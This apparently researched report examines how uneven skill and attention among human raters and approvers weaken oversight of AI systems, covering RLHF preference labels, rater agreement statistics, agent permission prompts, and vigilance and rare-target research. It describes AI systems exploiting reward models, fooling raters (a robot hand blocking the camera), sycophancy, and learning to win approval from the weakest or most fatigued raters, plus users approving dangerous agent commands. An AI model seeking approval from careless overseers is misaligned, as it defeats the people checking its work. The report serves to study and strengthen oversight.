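# Weak Links Among Human Raters: How Uneven Skill and Attention Can Be Exploited in AI Oversight

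## How human judgments train and check AI systems

Companies that build AI systems pay people to compare and score the systems' outputs, and they ask users to rate answers and approve actions. Some of these judgments are used to train later versions of a system, and others determine what it may do on someone's computer. These people differ in skill and attention, so a system rewarded for approval may learn to get it from the least skilled or attentive of them instead of doing the work well.

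A *rater* is any person who scores, compares or approves AI outputs, such as a paid annotator, a user or a reviewer. The *rater pool* is everyone who shares that work. A *weak link* is a rater who accepts bad outputs far more often than the rest of the pool, or a normally good rater who is temporarily performing badly.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors with popularising the present method. By 2023, RLHF was the main way to finish large language models, the programs behind chatbots, before release. Developers start with a model that has learned from a huge body of writing to continue text and,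 in most cases, has then learned to imitate example answers.

Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual rating interface. The rater reads a conversation and two candidate answers to its last message, then marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no tie option. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only a *preference label*, a record of which answer the rater judged better. They ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. If both answers are wrong, the label marks the less wrong one.

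Most of these raters work through data vendors. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, in which labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks and the developer discards more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. Casper and colleagues note that in the early years OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and that it selected raters partly for agreement with its own researchers.

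Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts ratings and gives any answer a single number, its reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that happens to share its title with Lambert's book, set out the usual link between rewards and choices, the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

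Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between them. If A has reward 3 and B has reward 2, the gap is 1 and a rater should pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards and can't show whether either answer is good.

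Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find the score gap that makes the observed labels most likely. If 100 raters compare A with B and 73 pick A, that gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If 30 of the 100 instead click without reading and split evenly, A's count drops to about 66 and the gap shrinks to about 0.67, with A still ahead. But if those 30 all pick B, say because it is longer, A's count drops to about 51 and the reward model scores the two answers almost alike. Careless raters therefore do more damage when they err in the same direction than when they err at random, because they can erase or reverse the gap. The formula treats every label as coming from the same kind of judge, but, as Liu and colleagues point out, real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

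A real dataset seldom has a hundred labels for one pair of answers. Developers train the reward model on many different pairs, typically starting from a language model whose last layer has been replaced to output a single number. The reward model therefore scores unrated answers by whatever raters liked in the rated ones.

In the last step developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model toward what scored well. The algorithm maximises

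average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model that entered this step and τ sets its strength. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the language model may drift into exploiting the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better. Some developers skip the reward model altogether: direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, adjusts the language model straight from the preference labels using the same formula, so bad labels do their damage there too.

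Even careful raters can approve behavior that isn't good. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people rated flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three dimensions. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference on the screen.

### Feedback from users, and approval of an agent's actions

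Ordinary users also judge AI outputs. A chatbot may put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, or occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. The user sees their own conversation and one or two replies, usually without grading instructions. According to Lambert, some developers train future models on these judgments, while others use them only to compare models. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per request and, according to Lambert, trains on which one the user picks.

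This feedback is cheap, and Casper and colleagues expect tight budgets to push companies to use it and end up with biased or even deliberately poisoned data. The person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Lambert lists it as an open question whether they should, since they may reward a model for agreeing with them, which encourages the fault known as sycophancy.

In the remaining setting, people approve or reject an AI agent's actions. An *agent* is an AI system that can act as well as answer, for example by running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user is the judge, often while doing other work, and each verdict permits or blocks a single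 proposed action. Verdicts can also affect training indirectly, since some users opt in to letting Anthropic train on their data.

Claude Code users approve nearly all requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% in August. The company attributes part of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

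Fitting a model to preference labels averages over many of them, which reduces the effect of any single wrong label. A wrong approval, however, takes effect immediately, with no other rater to outvote it.

### What people still judge in 2026

AI models now give many of the scores that people once gave. In *Lecture 7* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert calls AI feedback the default because it is cheaper. A human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. An early version was Anthropic's constitutional AI of 2022, in which people wrote a list of principles and a model picked whichever of two answers fitted them better. A newer method uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert's example is a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. An answer must name exactly five, each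 from a different culture and period, and earns further credit for being clear and engaging. An AI judge checks answers against the list, and its scores serve as the reward.

Length, like cost, limits how much people can judge directly. A single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton, who work on oversight at Google DeepMind, call fast human judgment of such records hopelessly impractical. They expect people to design the rules that AI judges work under, audit the results and revise the rules.

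AI developers still use human raters. Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Spending gives a rough idea of the scale of human work. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to produce and judge training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. Lawyers can earn $400 an hour for such work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

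AI developers used to buy labels from data vendors but now ask for tasks, simulated environments and automatic checkers, according to a Chinese industry report, 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers checked the results. Her next job was the older kind of rating, in which she scored a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. She was briefed on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

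When people write rules for an AI judge instead of scoring answers themselves, their mistakes spread further, because a bad line in a rubric distorts the score of every answer checked against it, whereas a bad comparison spoils only one label. An AI judge can also reward wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using an AI judge's scores as the reward. The scores kept climbing, but true accuracy peaked early and then fell. When they added a second model that argued against each solution, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak, closing about 45% of the gap to the accuracy achieved by training on the correct answers. This fits a rule of thumb reported by Lambert that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Training can easily reinforce a consistent error, so oversight depends heavily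 on the people who audit the judge.

Approval of actions is also shifting from people to models. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions, at first on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Human reviewers are therefore left with fewer decisions, but a larger share of those decisions are hard.

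### False approval rate and kappa

The *false approval rate* is the share of bad outputs that a rater accepts as good. A rater who reviews 20 bad outputs and accepts 5 has a rate of 25%, regardless of how many good outputs they also review. The overall approval rate is a poor guide to the false approval rate. If 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous and a user approves 970, the user's false approval rate could be 0%, if the 30 refused commands include all 10 dangerous ones, or 100%, if they include none.

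Before it changed the default, Anthropic directly measured how often people approve dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, so the false approval rate was 86.4%. The automatic checker let through 116 of the same commands, or 11%. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them laxer than developers at work, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. A more important limit for finding weak links is that each tester saw only one dangerous command. The rate is therefore an average for the group, and it would take many test cases per person to learn whether everyone was equally lax or a careful minority did most of the refusing.

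Often nobody knows which outputs are bad. Researchers can then at least ask how far raters agree, after allowing for the agreement that luck alone would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters each approve 90 of 100 outputs and give the same verdict on 84. If each had approved 90% at random, both would approve 81% of the time and both would reject 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Their kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each rater had approved only half the outputs, chance agreement would be 50%, and 84 matching verdicts would give a kappa of 0.68.

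Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two people who accept the same polished but incorrect answers will score well on it, while an expert paired with a careless colleague will score badly.

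## Skill, mistakes and legitimate disagreement

Much of the worry about weak links rests on the premise that some raters consistently approve bad outputs more often than others do. Raters disagree a lot, but that doesn't establish the premise, because careful and competent people disagree too.

### Four causes of disagreement

Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one answer says "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater correctly preferred the second answer, since Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma in 2018. A rater who picked Zuma might lack skill, in this case by not knowing who the president is, or might have been careless and clicked without reading. They might also have understood the instructions to favour short answers,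 and so have judged a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer is that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other is a list of methods. Two raters can read both answers closely, understand the task in the same way and still choose differently. No fact would show that either had made a mistake.

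Of these four causes, only lack of skill and carelessness make a rater a weak link. Asking the same question again later and explaining the instructions better both help to tell the causes apart.

| Cause of the unusual verdict | Same question, asked again | After clearer instructions | Weak link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Usually the same verdict | Usually the same verdict | Yes |
| Careless or empty answer | Often a different verdict | Still unreliable | Yes |
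| Different reading of the instructions | Same verdict | Verdict changes | No |
| Different values | Same verdict | Same verdict | No |

An unskilled rater and a rater with unusual values look alike on both checks. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the output was bad.

A survey of the field, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), traces disagreement to the material, the design of the task and the raters. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Lack of skill can be systematic, as when confident prose always misleads a rater.

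### How often raters agree

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The same year, Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed about 63% of the time with the crowd workers who compared answers for its helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, and correcting for this gives kappas of roughly 0.46 and 0.26. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75% when it screened raters for agreement with its own researchers.

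Later agreement figures are no higher. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of answers and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. Using a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements lightly, they found agreement of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Raters were split on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody felt strongly. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one rater who considered it clearly better.

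The researchers then read samples of the split pairs to find out why raters disagreed. A split could have more than one cause. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the splits in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Vague requests, where the answers reflected different interpretations, contributed to 20% and 22%. Formatting and literary taste were also common causes. Errors in an answer contributed to only 14% and 24% of the splits.

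This suggests that most disagreement is legitimate, but it may understate the mistakes. A rater who prefers the longer answer may like detail or may be using length as a substitute for checking the content, and the label is the same either way. The researchers themselves agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas just under 0.6. If all the raters of a pair missed the same error, they didn't disagree, so the pair never entered the sample.

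People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had originally found one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again 59% of the time (17 of 29).

Such wavering can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose a person has a usual favourite in each pair and picks it 80% of the time. Their choices in two sittings will match 68% of the time, because they pick the favourite both times in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and the other answer both times in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Two different people with the same favourites and the same wavering would also agree 68% of the time, so they could disagree on almost a third of all pairs despite having identical skill and values. Ten people are too few to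 establish the real rate, but the calculation shows that a disagreement does not always reflect a difference between people.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026, at the machine-learning conference ICML) and ask whether some ratings express any preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same habit in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 raters each scored the same 150 requests that someone might make of an AI system, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

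Ghafouri and colleagues began by finding pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is unclear because the main text gives 136 of 683 pairs (20%), while an appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored the same answer to the same message more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One rater saw the message "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers thought the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a judgment on the spot and weighed things differently each time. For example, one person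 gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion. In one of them, the rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the question. The last case looked like real ambivalence.

These examples show that careless and empty ratings exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores conflicted. They also had to guess what each rater was thinking.

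Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test whether wording alone changes a rater's score. They judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent in substance, and on those pairs 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. The rate varied widely by subject, from 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor requests. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the swings to surface wording, but lack of skill may explain some of them, since a rater who doesn't know how a reactor works can't easily see that the two requests are equivalent.

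### What the filter removed

The most important result for weak links is the effect of removing inconsistent raters. According to the abstract, filtering them out flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Both figures need correcting in light of the paper's appendix.

For this test the researchers measured inconsistency differently. They had AI models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each rater and theme

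inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of that rater's scores drawn at random

Variance measures how widely scores spread. A ratio near 0 means a rater gives similar scores to everything in a theme, and a ratio of 1 means scores within the theme are as scattered as the rater's scores overall. Most raters had ratios below 1. The ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

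Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters in the other half. If the halves are equal in size, the average for the whole pool lies midway between them, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and recorded whether the majority scored each request above 50. Panels from the consistent half of the raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from the whole pool on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150, but only the first count measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. Verdicts also flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests, aiming for 64% of them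 to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

A change in verdicts on about one request in nine is still substantial, but whether it is an improvement depends on what the ratio measures. The ratio has a serious weakness because PluriHarms contains requests of very different severity within the same theme. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request that involves children and 20 to every request about privacy. This rater counts as perfectly consistent because the spread within each theme is zero. Another rater judges each request on its details and gives scores from 10 to 90 within both themes. This rater's ratio is close to 1, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But if the requests do range from innocent to dangerous, the second rater is the better judge.

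The same weakness might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because a rater who condemns everything on a sensitive topic will give high harm scores that vary little.

The filter removed raters whose scores varied within a topic, and these raters tended to be more lenient. Some were probably careless, but others may have seen less danger or drawn finer distinctions. Li and colleagues, who collected the data, treat such disagreement as information about people. They found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, while people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ones. These effects were small, since demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% in combination with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency either, so the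 filter probably didn't single out one demographic group, though it did favour the stricter view of what counts as harmful.

Nobody had established correct verdicts for the 150 requests, so the experiment can't show that the remaining raters judged better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A filter based on scores for exact repeats, such as the three for "Hello", would target careless answers more directly. The researchers recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget.

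### The lone expert, the comforting rater and the rare moral view

Suppose five raters check 100 mathematical solutions, of which 20 contain a subtle error. One rater is an expert and rejects only those 20. The other four miss the errors and approve everything. The expert agrees with the majority on 80 solutions and each of the others on all 100, so a manager who ranks raters by agreement will put the expert last. But the expert's false approval rate is 0% and everyone else's is 100%. Strictly speaking, the other four aren't weak links either, because none of them does much worse than the rest of the pool. They share an error, and firing the lowest-ranked rater would remove the only person who catches it.

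A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" is a harder case. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a helpful answer is informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and something to act on to a third. A rater who sticks to any one of these meanings will pass every test of consistency. The instructions can add to the confusion. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants and then rate several replies. According to the guide, an excellent reply is accurate, helpful and "appropriately warm" in style, but raters must decide for themselves how far warmth can make up for a factual slip.

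This rater might approve a kind reply that wrongly tells a user to ignore a dangerous symptom. A system rewarded for approval gains as much from that as from a careless approval. But the rater has done the task as they understood it, and replacing them won't help if the next person reads the guide the same way. It makes sense to explain to the rater that accuracy comes first. If they then start rejecting such replies, the instructions were at fault. If they keep approving them, the rater is a weak link who either can't spot the errors or isn't looking for them.

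When a rater holds a rare moral view, it is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose only one rater approves of a chatbot suggesting ways to physically discipline a pet. Unless the developer has a rule on the matter, that rater hasn't falsely approved anything, because no correct verdict exists. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes an approach called extension, in which raters apply the judgment of the system's designers on their behalf. Under extension, a rater who approves what the designers forbid has made an error, however sincere the rater's convictions. But if the ratings are meant to measure what the public thinks, removing that rater makes the result inaccurate. Developers therefore have to decide what the ratings are for before they can count false approvals on moral questions.

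### Do the differences last?

The best long-run evidence for lasting differences comes from simpler work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people for small online tasks. It focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. Over several months, workers described pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other people's were right. On the checking task, workers on average agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, and an individual's rate changed by about 3 points. A worker's average over the first five tasks predicted their quality in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

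That result is less impressive than it sounds because workers on the checking task had similar final scores. The standard deviation was 4 points, so a guess that everyone was average would have missed by only about 3. Question-writing scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the same guess would have missed by almost 5. Early scores were probably informative for that task.

In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to stricter or looser standards for accepting their work. Workers who fell below a strict standard tended to leave rather than improve, and the others carried on as before. This fits the idea that the quality of each person's work on a given task is fairly fixed.

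This carries over only partly to rating AI outputs. All the workers had an approval record of at least 95% on the site, and those in the long-term group had chosen to stay. The researchers judged accuracy by majority vote, which penalises a lone expert. That was safe here because almost anyone can check whether a dog in a photograph is catching a frisbee. When the researchers checked 1,000 items themselves, they agreed with the majority on 98.2%. A majority of generalists is unlikely to do as well on legal advice or long computer programs.

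Ghafouri and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from PluriHarms, that inconsistency is not a stable, predictable personal trait. In their statistical model, after allowing for demographics, differences between raters made up about 11% of the remaining variation in the inconsistency ratio, and differences between themes about half. But their main argument is that a rater's background doesn't predict the ratio, and a trait can be stable even if age, education and politics don't predict it. Hata and colleagues based their predictions on samples of a person's work instead.

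The two studies are compatible if a rater's skill is specific to a kind of task. A rater may be reliable on poetry but unreliable on chemistry for years. That supports a modest form of the first premise, and means that a single overall score for each rater will hide many of the weak links.

### Working conditions

Skill that varies by subject matters more when raters can't choose their subjects. Contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini used to be able to skip requests they lacked the expertise to judge, for instance in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Google told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to stop letting raters skip for that reason, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Under such a rule, good raters become weak links on requests outside their expertise.

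Time limits have a similar effect. A Guardian investigation, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), follows a GlobalLogic rater who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. An earlier Bloomberg article, quoted by OSNews, found limits as short as three minutes for raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that Google's guidelines at the time told raters they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check". One training example asked them to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood-pressure drug, where a rater who followed the instructions perfectly could still approve a dangerous dose.

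Many people work under such conditions. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, according to one estimate in The Nation (2025). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems. Pay has sometimes been very low as well. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on the people whose work helped make ChatGPT less toxic. These accounts establish the pressures on raters, but none measures how many more bad answers people approve as a result.

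Some raters respond to the pressure or the tedium by having a chatbot do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two knew of colleagues who had been fired for it, and one said this happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

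Other contractors check for chatbot use by looking for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. OpenAI forbids them to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable. Chatbot use is harder to spot in a bare preference label than in a written critique, because the label has no wording or punctuation to inspect. If several raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will also agree unusually well, and a manager who relies on kappa to measure agreement may mistake them for the best raters.

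Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage the training. The contractor either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Deliberate sabotage doesn't fit any of the four causes of disagreement, because reliably picking the worst answer takes skill. An entry test would not reveal such a rater, who could pass it honestly and start reversing answers afterwards.

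## How attention fails over a session and when problems are rare

An entry test shows how well someone judges outputs over a short stretch, usually while trying hard, but the work itself lasts for hours and most of the outputs may be fine. *Vigilance* is how well a rater keeps up full attention over a session and when problems are rare. A programmer may know what a command that deletes a database looks like and still approve one late in the afternoon, after sixty harmless requests. A skilled reviewer can therefore become a weak link during a session in a way that a test of knowledge would not predict.

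### The vigilance decrement

Psychologists call the decline in attention over a session the *vigilance decrement*. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though they say its cause is unsettled. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies in 1948. People watched a clock-like pointer that occasionally moved two steps instead of one, and after the first half hour they reliably missed more of the double steps. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the research since then, Klein and Feltmate (2025) write that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging for companies that rely on notices asking users to review carefully.

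People watching Mackworth's pointer had only a moment to notice each double step, whereas a rater usually has the output on screen until they give a verdict. This difference may matter because, according to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal stays in view.

A reviewer can start missing more for several reasons. Signal detection theory separates two of them with a pair of numbers:

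d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, so the false approval rate is 1 − H. F is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The *sensitivity*, d′, is how well the reviewer tells bad outputs from good ones. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer wants before rejecting an output. The table follows an invented reviewer who starts the day with a sensitivity of 2.

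| State of the reviewer | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | False approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| More reluctant to object | 50% | 2% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Worse at telling bad from good | 69% | 31% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Approves every second output unread | 42% | 8% | 58% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The reluctant reviewer can tell good outputs from bad as well as before, but accepts three times as many bad ones. The reviewer who skips every second output seems both less sensitive and more reluctant, although only how often they look has changed.

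Researchers still disagree about which of these happens. Reviews from the 1970s mostly found a stricter criterion. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity usually fell too, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these experiments raise hardly any false alarms, so F has no room to fall and a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity. To test this, they had people read a stream of words and respond to four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in other animals as near misses. When they compared only the real targets with the near misses, people had become stricter over time but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to dismiss lost sensitivity everywhere. That seems right, since we can't tell from a single word task what happens in radiology or code review.

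One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people start a session expecting more targets than they will get, then gradually report fewer until their reports match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation. If it is correct, part of what looks like fatigue is the reviewer learning that problems are rare.

### Rare problems

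Rarity also causes misses when people can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005 by having participants search for target objects in displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of correct "nothing here" answers.

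*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the experiment but let some participants correct their answers. Twenty people looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays, and the participants knew roughly which to expect. Half of them answered as in the original study and missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed about as many at first, but only 4%, 10% and 10% after corrections. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which people noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Users who approve an AI agent's command by mistake may not be able to correct it, because the command may have deleted files by the time they notice.

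Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the effect in radiology. Readers there spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that the effect would appear. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 specialists at a hospital. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. Later, six of the specialists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. The 14 specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, and the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the special session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

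This is the best evidence that a skilled person can be a weak link for a while, because the readers showed their skill in the special session. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, though. In the special session, the readers knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them, which might have been expected to make them less careful. The false alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the special session, but that difference could be due to chance. With these rates, the formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the special session, with a stricter criterion in the clinic. Reluctance to object seems to explain some of the misses, and poorer discrimination or failure to look may explain the rest.

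How rare each kind of problem is also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 forbidden items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so inattention may not fully explain the misses. Even so, a reviewer who regularly corrects small bugs may still miss a rare command that sends passwords to a stranger.

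*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found that even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was too easy.

The latest explanation is daydreaming. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, the rarity of targets added little to predicting misses once mind wandering was taken into account. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that daydreaming explains everything, since some of the statistical comparisons were close. Daydreamers also took slightly longer over displays without a target, so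 a manager who flags suspiciously fast verdicts would miss some inattention.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

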